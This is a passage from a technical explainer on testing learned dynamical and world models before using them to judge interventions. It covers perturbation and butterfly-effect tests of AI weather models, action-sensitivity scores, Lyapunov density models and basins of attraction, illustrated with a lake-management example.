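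A reference growth rate helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose predictions separate at 0.5 per day for interventions common in the records. If they also separate at 0.5 per day for a new plan, the divergence is probably ordinary chaos. A rate of 2 per day would mean something about the plan is different. The authority could then retrain the model from different random starts and repeat the test. Erratic behaviour depends on chance details of the fit, so it will usually change from one model to the next. Models that have learned a real threshold should place it at similar values.

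This isn't conclusive, since models with the same design can share a flaw, and some interventions really do make a system more chaotic. A reference from the real system is better, and if the system is simple enough, the reference can be estimated from its recorded data. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) estimates exponents with the Rosenstein algorithm, which finds similar states in a recorded series and tracks how fast they separate. For more complex systems, the reference usually has to come from a trusted simulator.

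The test can also miss a fault that lies later on the path. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) describes a learned version of the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. The model's trajectory looked normal at first, but at time 139.5 it entered a region close to the vertical axis, where the learned equations differ from the true ones. It then fell below zero height, far from the states the real system visits. A perturbation test over the first 100 units of time would probably have found nothing unusual.

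### When predictions stay together

Some models, most clearly tree-based ones, hardly respond to perturbations outside their data, whatever the real system does. A decision tree sorts the records into groups using cutoffs, such as an inflow of 0.55, and predicts the average outcome of each group, so its prediction is constant beyond the last cutoff.

Suppose the authority trains a tree on clear lakes with inflows up to 0.60, and the tree's last group contains the lakes with inflows above 0.55. The tree predicts the same concentration, about 0.59, for inflows of 0.80 and 0.81, so the difference δ_T is zero. This is falsely reassuring, because lakes with these inflows settle at about 1.8. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so they are also flat outside their data. The rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied drifted back towards familiar states. They could be falsely reassuring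 too, because two slightly different starts might drift to the same place.

A model's predictions can also diverge too slowly. Suppose that small errors in a real system grow exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per day. An error of 0.01 then grows to 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.5, in ten days. In a model whose growth rate is eight times smaller, the same error grows only to about 0.02 in that time, and would take 80 days to reach 1.5. Two ten-day runs of the model would therefore nearly agree, although the real system could end up 1.5 away from either.

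If the model's predictions separate just as slowly for familiar interventions, comparing the plan with them doesn't reveal this problem, because the plan looks equally stable. The comparison has to use a growth rate from the real system or from a simulator that reproduces it.

### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models have this problem. They learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours to a day ahead, and they make longer forecasts by repeatedly feeding their predictions back in as input. On many common measures, they are more accurate than the best physics-based models.

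In the atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow fast at small scales, especially in storm clouds, and then spread to larger scales. The smaller the disturbance, the faster it grows at first, so better measurements eventually stop extending the forecast. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and simulations suggest that it limits weather forecasts to about two weeks. It is a stronger effect than ordinary chaos, in which small differences grow at the same rate regardless of their size.

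In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, one of the first AI models to outperform a leading physics-based model, with ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each model from five slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. In one experiment, the differences were as large as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. The variance of the winds across the five runs then grew at 1.7 per day in ICON and, after an initial dip, at 2.2 per day in Pangu-Weather.

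In the other experiment, the initial differences were 1,000 times smaller. ICON's variance grew much faster at first than it had with the larger differences. Pangu-Weather's rose only 3.1-fold in three days, compared with 2.3-fold before, and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Yet the two models' three-day forecasts of high-altitude wind were about equally accurate. A good reference can also take a lot of computation. The most detailed ICON simulation took 1.3 million processor-core hours, while each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16.

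Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same slow growth in their own AI models, some trained on real weather and others on output from a simplified climate simulator. They suspected that the cause was the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this with the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which they could include or omit those motions.

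The system has eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, arranged in a ring, and each is coupled to 32 fast ones. With the settings they used, each slow variable follows

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

The first term transfers motion around the ring, the second is friction, and the constant 20 drives the system. The last term is the combined effect of the fast variables Yᵢⱼ. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks of identical design on either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables, with time steps of one, five or ten times the simulator's own. They measured exponents by starting with a difference of 0.0001, rescaling it after every step, and counting only the growth in the slow variables. The table gives averages over 20 starting states:

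| System | Growth rate of slow-variable errors, per time unit |
|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 ± 6.3 |
| Network trained on all variables, shortest step | 26.8 ± 6.5 |
| Network trained on slow variables, shortest step | 3.05 ± 1.84 |
| Network trained on slow variables, longest step | 2.81 ± 1.59 |

The last exponent is about one-eighth of the true one. If one time unit stands for five days of weather, as researchers usually assume, tiny errors double about every four hours in the true system and every 30 hours in that network. Using the shortest step made little difference when the fast variables were missing.

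The network with the realistic exponent made worse forecasts, with errors in the slow variables about seven times larger than those of the network trained on slow variables with the longest step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network trained on the slow variables learns the average effect of the fast ones without the rapid error growth they cause. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because the network trained on all variables also began with a poorer fit. At the shortest step, its error after a single step was 0.038, compared with 0.0056 for the network trained on slow variables.

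The same study found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separately trained networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Run on its own, the 24-hour network made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small differences grew slowly whatever their size. The 1-hour network was skilful for only 2.0 days, but small differences grew quickly in it, and the smallest grew fastest, much as in ICON. Some of the lost skill probably comes from the 1-hour network taking 24 steps for each day of forecast, since each step can add an error.

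Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. Early differences between its runs should have grown most strongly where it rained, but they did not always do so, and at the smallest scales the runs eventually differed by more than is physically possible. They also caution that disagreeing with a physics-based model does not by itself make an AI model wrong.

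Their other test was to train models to predict the past. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase small differences, so a calculation that runs backwards amplifies every error. When they ran the Lorenz 96 equations backwards, the values blew up within a fraction of a time unit. The network trained on all Lorenz 96 variables with the shortest step also blew up when run backwards. But an AI model trained on real weather predicted the past skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its counterpart that predicted the future. Success at predicting the past is therefore a sign that a model of a system with friction and mixing has not learned the fast processes.

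### Growth for the wrong reason

A model can produce a realistic growth rate by accident. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated their small-difference experiment with six AI models. The differences grew rapidly at first in only some of them. In two of these, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the rapid growth came from numerical noise and disappeared entirely when the models ran on a CPU instead of a GPU.

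Selz and Craig therefore checked five further features of the butterfly effect. Early differences should appear where it rains, have a different pattern from those in ordinary forecasts, start at small scales and grow mainly through air that spreads out or converges. The fifth is a limit on predictability that remains however small the initial difference is. No AI model showed these features in a physically consistent way. In the models with noise, the differences were spread evenly over the map and levelled off at less than a tenth of the physically expected size.

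A simple control is to run the model twice with no perturbation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with Pangu-Weather and got identical results. They also found that less precise arithmetic made small differences grow noticeably faster.

More recent models generate many possible forecasts by adding random noise internally, and are trained to give them a realistic spread. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of these models with a physics-based ensemble. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. But at scales of about 400 km, NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the expected variance and did not catch up. The other three started with about as much variance as the physics-based ensemble, whose variance at that scale was already at its maximum, so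 the comparison could not show how quickly they would amplify smaller differences.

Selz and Craig's two studies and the one by Chen and colleagues all start from the same summer day, which had strong storms over North America. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used starting dates in every month of two years, so the slow growth is not limited to that day.

### Accurate forecasts and wrong sensitivities

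A model that forecasts well can therefore have the wrong sensitivity to small perturbations. How much this matters depends on the size of the perturbation. Pangu-Weather amplified differences as large as today's measurement uncertainty at roughly the right rate. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect becomes dominant only when that uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its current size. Perturbing an AI weather model by a realistic amount may therefore give a usable estimate of uncertainty, but a much smaller perturbation will make the forecast look far too certain.

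Learned models can reproduce the true system's exponents. The model in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture* closely matched all the exponents of a smaller Lorenz 96 system with fast and slow variables. In simpler tests, models had the right exponents when they were trained to reproduce the system's long-term behaviour, but not when they were trained with plain regression. *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (2026) also warns that short-term accuracy does not guarantee correct exponents. Conventional training added exponents that the true system does not have and almost never recovered the negative one, while the two proposed designs recovered all the true exponents in every run.

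A model can also have accurate sensitivities where its forecasts are poor. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found this in a network trained on the three-variable Lorenz system. The network's forecast errors were large in the most unstable region, as any model's would be, but its sensitivities matched the true ones best there. Judged by forecast accuracy alone, the network would have appeared to have learned the least in that region.

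### Do predictions change when the action changes?

So far the perturbations have mostly been small changes in the starting state, which should not change the predicted future much unless the system is sensitive to them. Changing the action usually should have a larger effect. If a model predicts nearly the same future whatever the authority does, its predictions will look very stable but be useless for choosing between plans.

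*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) includes sensitivity to interventions among the capabilities that distinguish a world model from an ordinary predictor. Like Vakalis's audit, a test of this sensitivity keeps the starting state fixed and changes only the action. An action sensitivity ratio relates the change in the prediction to the change in the action, and a counterfactual outcome divergence measures how far apart the outcomes of two courses of action are.

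A large response isn't necessarily a correct one, so it is better to compare it with the true response where possible. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, run a simulator and a model with and without a small change in the action. If Δ is the true effect of the change and Δ̂ is the predicted effect, their score is

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

A score of 0 means the model predicts the change exactly, and a model that predicts no change scores 1. For example, a push speeds up the earlier robot from 5.0 to 5.2 metres per second. A model that predicts 5.0 both with and without the push scores 1. A model that predicts 6.0 without the push and 6.2 with it scores 0, because both predictions are 1.0 too high and the error cancels.

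Gaggar and colleagues used this score to compare three kinds of training data, with 100,000 interactions of each kind. One set covered the robot's workspace evenly, one contained expert demonstrations, and one contained demonstrations with random noise added to each action. The two models trained on demonstrations predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise predicted the effects of changed actions about 16% more accurately in a cube-pushing task and 48% more accurately in a peg-insertion task. The model trained on the evenly spread data did worst on both measures, probably because that data was spread too thinly.

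Expert data cause this problem because experts choose actions to suit the situation. If authorities always make deep cuts in very turbid lakes and shallow cuts in slightly turbid ones, a model can predict the outcome from the state of the lake alone. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that models trained on expert runs were less sensitive to actions around the states that experts favour. It adds that low sensitivity does not always mean the predictions are wrong, since some actions have little effect.

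A model can respond too weakly to actions and still respond strongly to other changes. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) examined, for each training run, 579 cases in which changing the action visibly changed the next image. The model's predictions moved much less than they should have. Altering the encoded starting state in a random direction, by as much as the action should have changed the next state, moved the predictions far more. Testing only perturbations of the starting state would therefore have missed the weak response to actions.

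Similar tests are possible for systems other than robots. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) splits a simulated company's history into three branches, such as aggressive growth and cost cutting. It then scores whether a prediction for one branch is closer to that branch's actual outcome than to the others, and subtracts the score of a model that does not receive the actions. Only one of four methods scored significantly above zero. A forecasting model with extra training on the task scored exactly zero, and the other two methods scored below zero.

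Randomness makes the true effect harder to define. *WhatIf* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a random number U, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. In one model, the outcome is U whichever action is taken, so switching actions changes nothing. In the other, the outcome is U after the first action and −U after the second, so switching reverses the sign of every outcome. Both models predict the same bell curve for each action, so comparing those predictions with data cannot show which model is right. An authority that cares only about the range of likely outcomes can ignore the difference, because both actions give the same range. The difference matters if the authority wants to know what would have happened to one particular lake under another plan.

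Anyone who runs this test on a model that uses random numbers should also use the same ones in both runs, or some of the difference will come from those numbers instead of the perturbation. Selz and Craig did this with GenCast, a weather model that generates forecasts from random noise.

These comparisons with true effects require two runs from exactly the same state. Gaggar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their score to simulations, and that nobody has yet established how closely the score relates to successful planning.

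### Training for low sensitivity

Dao and colleagues use perturbations during training instead of as a check afterwards. They add a small random change γ to a surrogate's parameters φ and see how much its average prediction over the recorded designs moves. The surrogate's sensitivity is the probability that it moves by at least α:

S = Pr( |mean of f_{φ+γ}(x) over records − mean of f_φ(x) over records| ≥ α )

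Training then minimises the ordinary fitting error plus a multiple of S. It also adjusts the distribution of γ, within narrow limits, to make S as large as possible, so the surrogate is trained against the most damaging small changes. This is meant to select the least sensitive of the surrogates that fit the records equally well.

They added this penalty to 11 search methods on six Design-Bench tasks. The best design's score improved in 56 of the 66 combinations and fell in three. The 56 gains averaged 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Over all 66 combinations, the average change was about 1.8 points, or 1.3 if we exclude one case that gained 30. Many gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On the Ant task, for example, plain gradient ascent's score rose from 0.299 to 0.314, while repeated runs typically varied by about 0.035. The higher score was still far below that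 of the best design in the data.

In more detailed tests on two tasks, the penalty made results slightly worse early in the search and better later, as one would expect if it mainly helps far from the data. It also reduced prediction errors on unseen DNA sequences.

S is a weak check on a single proposal because it averages over the records. If a parameter change raises half the predictions by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, the average stays the same, so S does not detect the change. To check a particular plan, the authority would have to measure how far the prediction for that plan moves. This check would also be less informative for a surrogate trained with the penalty, because training has already pushed it towards small responses, whether or not they are correct.

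A model should not be trained for low sensitivity if the real system is sensitive. A surrogate that responds smoothly to every change in inflow will be wrong about a lake close to its threshold. The model can instead be trained to match the true sensitivities. *Second-order consistency* does this for chaotic systems by comparing the model's rates of change with the true ones. Matching second derivatives as well generally improved accuracy along the system's normal paths, but it did not prevent failures like the one near the vertical axis. The method also requires the equations or a good simulator to calculate the true rates of change, and the water authority may have neither.

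## Can a familiar-looking intervention lead to unfamiliar states?

Two predicted paths can stay close together, and so pass a perturbation test, while both lead into a region with no records. A distance score can also miss this if it covers only the proposed action and the lake's present state. To find out whether a plan leads to unfamiliar states, the authority also has to check the later states, which it relies on the model to predict.

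### How errors build up

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the next input, so an error at one step affects all later steps. Suppose that each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After t steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.5, the error can reach 1.13 after ten steps. With L = 0.8, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total never exceeds 0.05. The authority can therefore infer little about the accuracy of a long rollout from the accuracy of a single step unless it also knows how much the system amplifies or shrinks errors.

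The error added at each step also depends on where the path goes. In one proof in *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) assume that this error can grow in inverse proportion to the density of the data, so it can be ten times larger where records are ten times sparser. A small error may then push the predicted path into a sparser region, where the next error can be larger.

### The least familiar step

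Even with a perfect model, some plans would be unsafe to evaluate from the records, because the real lake may enter a state that no recorded lake has been in. Suppose the authority compares two three-step plans. The table gives the density of the records around each step's combination of lake state and action.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Worst-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
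| Plan B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

Plan A ranks above plan B if we check only the first step or average the densities along each path (0.167 for A and 0.09 for B). B ranks higher on the worst-step score, which is −ln of the lowest density on the path. Averaging −ln density also ranks B higher here, but on a longer path it can hide a single bad step. A plan with 49 steps at 0.30 and one at 0.001 averages 1.3, which looks better than the 2.5 of a plan that stays at 0.08 throughout.

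Kang and colleagues turn the worst-step score into a rule for choosing actions. They start from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a controller can keep a system near a resting point. A Lyapunov function assigns an energy to every state. If some action can always keep the energy from rising, the system can stay in low-energy states forever. Their Lyapunov density model uses unfamiliarity in place of energy.

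Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when someone takes action a in state s, and let P(s, a) be the density of the records there. A continuous function G is a Lyapunov density model if it meets two conditions:

1. For every s and a, there is a next action a′ such that G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. For every s and a, G(s, a) ≥ −ln P(s, a).

Suppose the first action has a score of at most −ln c. By the first condition, the controller can always choose a next action that keeps the score at or below −ln c. By the second, −ln P is never larger than the score, so the density P stays at or above c as long as the controller keeps choosing such actions.

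A very large constant can meet both conditions, but it would rule out every action. The least restrictive choice is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −ln P(sₜ, aₜ) ]

This is the worst-step score of the best path that begins with a₀. Trying every path would take too long, so Kang and colleagues compute it by starting with G = −ln P and repeatedly applying the backup rule

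G(s, a) ← max{ −ln P(s, a), min over a′ of γ·G(f(s, a), a′) }

With γ = 1, this converges to the formula above. Suppose plan A allows no later choices and stays at its last step. The three steps start with scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 6.9. After one update the scores are 1.6, 6.9 and 6.9. After two they are all 6.9, so the first step's score now reflects the low density at the last step.

Taking the minimum over later actions assumes that someone will adjust the plan along the way. If the authority could leave plan A after the first step by an action with density 0.07 and then stay in familiar states, A's score would be only 2.7. This score suits a plan that the authority reviews every year. For an intervention that it makes once and cannot adjust, the authority should use the worst step on the path that actually follows.

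### Why looking further ahead is not enough

Checking the plain density for the next ten steps, say, instead can fail even with perfect knowledge of the system and the data, as Kang and colleagues show with a constructed example. A player moves along a row of numbered squares, starting at 0, and earns more by moving right. Half of the data comes from walking left to square −10 and standing still there. The other half comes from walking right to square 10, where the player does one of, say, 1,000 things at random. Each ordinary move has a density of 1/22, or 0.045, while each action at square 10 has a density of 0.000045.

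A planner that looks ten steps ahead goes right because every move it evaluates in that direction is familiar. From square 1 onwards the data contains no moves back, and the planner ends up at square 10, where every action is rare. A Lyapunov density model scores the first move right at 10.0 and the first move left at 3.1, so a threshold between those scores rules out the first move right.

How much of the dense region of the data a controller can stay in depends on how people collected the data. In another of the paper's examples, a system spirals away from its resting point if left alone. When the recorded actions were random and mostly close to zero, states far from the resting point were common in the data, but a controller limited to common actions could stay only in a tiny region. When the data came from a controller that stabilised the system, the limited controller could stay in most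 of the dense region.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee is exact if P and G are exact, but both are learned. Kang and colleagues train one network to estimate the density and another to estimate G from recorded transitions. The backup rule selects the next action with the lowest estimated G, so it tends to select actions whose G the network underestimates. To counter this, they add a penalty that raises the estimated G of unrecorded actions, much as conservative objective models lower their predictions at the points where a search ends.

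They also prove how far the guarantee weakens. Let ε now be the largest error in the learned log-density, and let δ collect the errors from fitting G. Without discounting (γ = 1), and for systems in which density and G eventually agree, the controller can keep

ln P ≥ ln c − δ·e^ε/c − ε

Because δ is divided by c, the guarantee is weakest at low thresholds. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a threshold of 0.08 guarantees a density of 0.063, but a threshold of 0.001 guarantees only about 0.00000001. Discounting also weakens the guarantee over time. With γ = 0.9, even without any fitting error, a threshold of 0.08 guarantees only about 0.000000001 after 20 steps.

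The bound also assumes that ε is small everywhere, but deep density models sometimes assign high densities to unfamiliar inputs. If the controller plans several steps ahead, it applies the threshold to states predicted by a learned dynamics model, so errors in those predictions matter too. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong in a region with plenty of data.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

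They tested the method on three simulated tasks. A one-legged robot had to hop to a target, with 12 state variables and 8.5 million recorded transitions. A spacecraft had to land on a pad, with 8 variables and 1.65 million transitions. In the third task, a controller gave insulin to a simulated patient to keep blood glucose near 140, with 2 variables and a million transitions. Each controller searched a learned model for the best action, either with no constraint or with a threshold on density, the variance of five models, or G.

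The controller with the Lyapunov density model earned the most reward on all three tasks when each method used its best threshold. The density and ensemble thresholds did better than the unconstrained controller, which rarely succeeded. Results depended heavily on the threshold. With a loose one the hopping robot fell over, and with a strict one it stood still, so it stayed within the data but did not reach the target.

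The comparison somewhat favours the new method. All the controllers planned only one step ahead, so the density threshold could not detect a trap two steps away. In the hopping and landing tasks, the researchers also labelled the points where runs had failed as having very low density before training G. Some of the advantage may therefore come from these labels.

Later methods use the same idea with other measures of unfamiliarity. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat a step with high ensemble disagreement as a failure and compute whether the robot can still avoid all failures from its current state. If it can't, a backup controller takes over. They measure disagreement about each transition because checking only the predicted state can miss unfamiliar transitions. In one demonstration, a simulated car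 drove into an area absent from the training data, and the model predicted that it would reappear somewhere safe.

In a related test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives. A filter based on the density of the state alone recognised 56% of the states from which a crash was unavoidable or had already happened. Including the action raised this to 87%, and ensemble disagreement reached 95%. In a harder task, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling it:

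| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Known failures and low density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Known failures and disagreement (main method) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Known failures and raw spread of predictions | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Unlike the raw spread, the main method subtracts the randomness that the ensemble's members predict. It led to a third fewer failures than a filter for known failures only, but most of the attempts that no longer failed ended unfinished rather than successful. It also overrode 38% of the robot's actions, while the filter overrode 7%.

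*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the worst-step score to an already trained controller. The controller generates several simulated runs, scores each by how familiar its least familiar step is, and uses part of the highest-scoring run as an example to follow. Across 12 navigation tasks, the average safety cost fell from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the limit, and the reward barely changed. It fell on nine tasks and rose on three. For a simulated humanoid with expert data, the share of runs that ended in failure fell from 0.20 to 0.10, but for a hopping robot with mediocre data it stayed at 1.

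Han and colleagues attribute the lower costs to data in which experts mostly avoided hazards, so familiar states were also safe. But if most of the lakes in an archive are turbid, keeping a lake close to the recorded states would leave it turbid.

### Two stable states and data from one

Familiarity is an especially poor guide when a system has several stable states, as the lake does. An equation simpler than the one used so far makes the calculation easier. Let x measure the condition of the lake, with +1 for clear, −1 for turbid and 0 for the tipping point between them:

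dx/dt = x − x³

Suppose all the authority's records come from clear lakes with x between 0.2 and 1.5. Dredging one lake would stir up sediment and briefly push x from 0.3 to −0.1. This is a small move compared with the range of the records, but at −0.1 the rate of change is −0.099, so the lake keeps getting worse. After five time units, x is almost exactly −1.

A model fitted to the clear lakes can predict the opposite. For instance, a tree-based model applies the rate at the edge of its data, 0.19 at x = 0.2, to states beyond that edge. It predicts that the lake climbs back to 0.2 within 1.6 time units and then recovers to +1. The model may fit every record perfectly, and its predicted final state looks ordinary, so only a check of the early part of the path would find anything unusual.

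The size of the move also can't tell us whether the lake will return to +1. Lakes at 1.8 and −0.1 are equally far outside the records, but only the one at 1.8 returns.

An intervention can also start with a state and an action that are common in the records, yet lead to a state outside them. Suppose construction near a lake adds a steady pressure of 0.45, so that dx/dt = x − x³ − 0.45. The records include many clear lakes that were under this pressure for five time units. In each, x fell from 1 to about 0.45 and recovered when the work stopped. A new project on a similar lake will last eight units. The lake leaves the recorded range after about 6.7 units, passes the tipping point at about 7.2, and stays turbid after the work ends.

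A check along the path can catch this. The model has records for the first 6.7 units, so it may predict the path well until it leaves them, and the authority can ignore any predictions after that. But a small error in the model can make the check fail. Near x = 0.58, the lake's tendency to recover almost cancels the pressure, and x falls at a rate of only 0.065. A model that overestimates the recovery by 0.07 would predict that the lake comes to rest at about 0.63, within the records, so the check would not flag the intervention.

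### Can a model learn a basin it has never seen?

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, treat each basin of attraction as a separate domain. Ordinary prediction error on the recorded data cannot show whether a model trained on only one basin generalises to the others, so they define two errors over starting states. The first compares how much time the real and predicted systems spend in each region. The second is the share of starting states for which the model gets the long-run behaviour wrong.

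They prove that if a model misses one of the stable states, both errors are proportional to the volume of its basin. In the simple lake equation, the turbid basin covers half the range of starting states between −2 and 2, so a model that predicts recovery from everywhere has a long-run error of 0.5, even if it is perfect for clear lakes. But the measure weights all starting states equally, so missing a basin that covers 1% of the range adds little to the error, even if the proposed intervention leads there.

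Their main negative result is that, among models that can represent any smooth system, infinitely many fit the training basin perfectly and still have at least some fixed amount of error elsewhere. Neither more data from the same basin nor a different training loss can rule these models out. In the lake example, data above 0.2 doesn't constrain a flexible curve below 0.2.

Göring and colleagues trained three common types of model on four runs from one basin of the Duffing system, which describes a damped oscillator with two resting points. All three failed to generalise to the other basin. The networks could represent both basins and learned them when the data covered both. But when the researchers continued training these networks on data from only one basin, the error in the other rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin stayed about the same. They also found that networks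 with the usual random starting values nearly always begin with a single stable state, which biases training towards systems with only one.

### What knowledge about the system can add

The same theory shows that knowing the form of the equation would help. Suppose the authority knows that the lake follows dx/dt = ax + bx³ but does not know a and b. Two measurements in clear lakes are enough to find them. A rate of 0.375 at x = 0.5 and one of −0.528 at x = 1.2 give a = 1 and b = −1, and the equation then predicts the turbid state at x = −1. Göring and colleagues prove more generally that if the modeller supplies a list of terms that includes the right ones, a single run from one basin usually determines the whole system. The exceptions are runs that follow a curve on which several equations give the same rates.

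The list has to be right, though. A quadratic fitted to the same clear lakes has no turbid state, and from −0.1 it predicts that x falls without limit. Here the poor fit would be a warning, since the quadratic is off by as much as 0.11 within the records. Smaller mistakes can be harder to notice. *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing* (Zhang and Cornelius, 2022) found that a model with exactly the right nonlinear terms could reconstruct complicated basins from as little as one run. But a tiny uncertainty in those terms could make its predictions no better than chance.

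Some models generalise without such help. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) used reservoir computers, which are networks with fixed random connections where training adjusts only the output. After training on ten runs from one basin of a Duffing system, a reservoir computer located the unseen resting point and usually predicted which basin a new run belonged to. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that the data do not guarantee a correct model, though a model may still be correct.

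The result depended on runs that started far from the resting points. When Norton and colleagues sampled the starting positions and velocities from −10 to 10, the model worked well. With a range of −4 to 4, it placed the unseen resting point near 1.11 instead of 3.16. An oscillator with enough energy swings past both resting points before it settles, so the runs from the wider range probably contained information about the other side. A clear lake that obeys the simple equation never crosses zero, so its records contain no comparable information.

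Basin boundaries remained difficult to predict. For a pendulum above three magnets, where the basins are finely interwoven, the model predicted the right magnet for 67% of starting states, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest one. In some oscillator runs, the prediction almost matched the true trajectory until the system came close to the unstable point, where a small error put the prediction on the wrong side.

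### Approaching a tipping point

So far, the only change in conditions has been a temporary push. If the authority permanently changes the inflow, it may also change which stable states exist. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, try to predict such changes by training one model on records from several settings. The model summarises each setting in a few numbers, which the researchers extrapolate to a new setting.

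Trede and colleagues identify three reasons why this usually fails. First, every parameter in an ordinary network may change with the setting, but in many real systems the setting affects only a few terms. The data leave the other effects poorly determined, and errors in them grow with distance from the training settings. Second, the network ties the position of a resting point to how fast the system returns to it, although the two can vary separately. Third, a model that predicts in fixed time steps treats the setting's effect as linear, although the true effect over a whole step is nonlinear. They penalise unnecessary dependence on the setting and use separate numbers for the position and the speed.

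With the first change, a model trained on the Lorenz system only at settings where it has two stable resting points reproduced the chaos that begins at a setting of about 24.74, which a standard model failed to do. With the second change, models of a chemical oscillator trained only on steady behaviour predicted both the start and the end of oscillations. These are small simulated systems in which the setting enters the equations in a simple way. The phosphorus inflow also enters the lake equation simply, as an added constant, but its effect in a real lake may be less simple.

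Neither change removes the error from predicting in fixed time steps, so the researchers derive a limit on how far to extrapolate. With one variable, let m be the factor by which the model multiplies a small disturbance in one step. The estimated error from assuming a straight-line dependence on the setting is (m − 1)²/2. With a tolerance of 0.02, they treat the model as reliable only at settings where m is between 0.8 and 1.2. This limit covers one source of error and assumes the model is otherwise right.

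Early-warning methods need less information. They look for signs in the lake's behaviour that a tipping point is near, most commonly slower recovery from small disturbances. Under a steady pressure h, the simple lake equation becomes dx/dt = x − x³ − h, and the clear state disappears when h exceeds 0.385. Small disturbances fade at a rate of 2 when h = 0, 0.86 when h = 0.3 and 0.19 when h = 0.38. If random weather keeps disturbing the lake, measurements one time unit apart have correlations of about 0.14, 0.42 and 0.83 at these three values of h. The authority can estimate these correlations from a long enough series of clear-water measurements, without having seen the turbid state.

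The authority can treat slower recovery as a warning against adding more pressure, but it can't tell from this what state the lake would move to. Recovery speed is also little help in predicting the effect of a sudden push. At h = 0 the lake recovers quickly from small disturbances, so there is no warning, yet dredging that takes it to −0.1 leaves it turbid.

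## How do the checks perform in models of weather and climate?

How quickly a lake recovers from small disturbances also helps predict how it would respond to a small but lasting push. Climate scientists call the change from an outside push, such as the warming from added heat, a forced response. Many learned climate models are emulators, which imitate a physical system or its simulator over time and are trained mostly on the climate of recent decades. An emulator can reproduce that climate well and still get a forced response wrong. This matters for interventions because every plan to cool the planet is an outside push.

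### From small nudges to lasting pushes

Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, proposes testing emulators with linear response theory. The modeller runs the system many times in pairs, where the two runs differ only by a tiny nudge δ to one variable, xⱼ, at the start. The response of another variable, xₖ, after time t is

Rₖⱼ(t) = (average xₖ(t) with the nudge − average xₖ(t) without it) / δ

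A lasting push amounts to a series of nudges, and for small pushes their effects add up. If fⱼ(t) is the push on xⱼ at time t, then xₖ changes by

Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ Rₖⱼ(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ

In the simple lake equation, dx/dt = x − x³ − h, small disturbances to a clear lake under no pressure fade at a rate of 2, so R(t) = e^(−2t). The formula predicts that a lasting pressure of 0.1 will eventually lower x by 0.05, and the true drop is 0.054. For a pressure of 0.3, it predicts a drop of 0.15, but the true drop is 0.21. For 0.4, it predicts a drop of 0.20, but the lake turns turbid. The theory is therefore a good test for small pushes but not for large ones.

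Researchers can sometimes estimate R without an experiment. According to the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, if a single variable's fluctuations are roughly normally distributed, R(t) equals the correlation between measurements a time t apart. Early-warning methods use the same correlation. But estimating R this way requires records of every variable that affects what happens next.

To see what missing variables do, Falasca used a system with one slow variable, x₁, and two fast ones:

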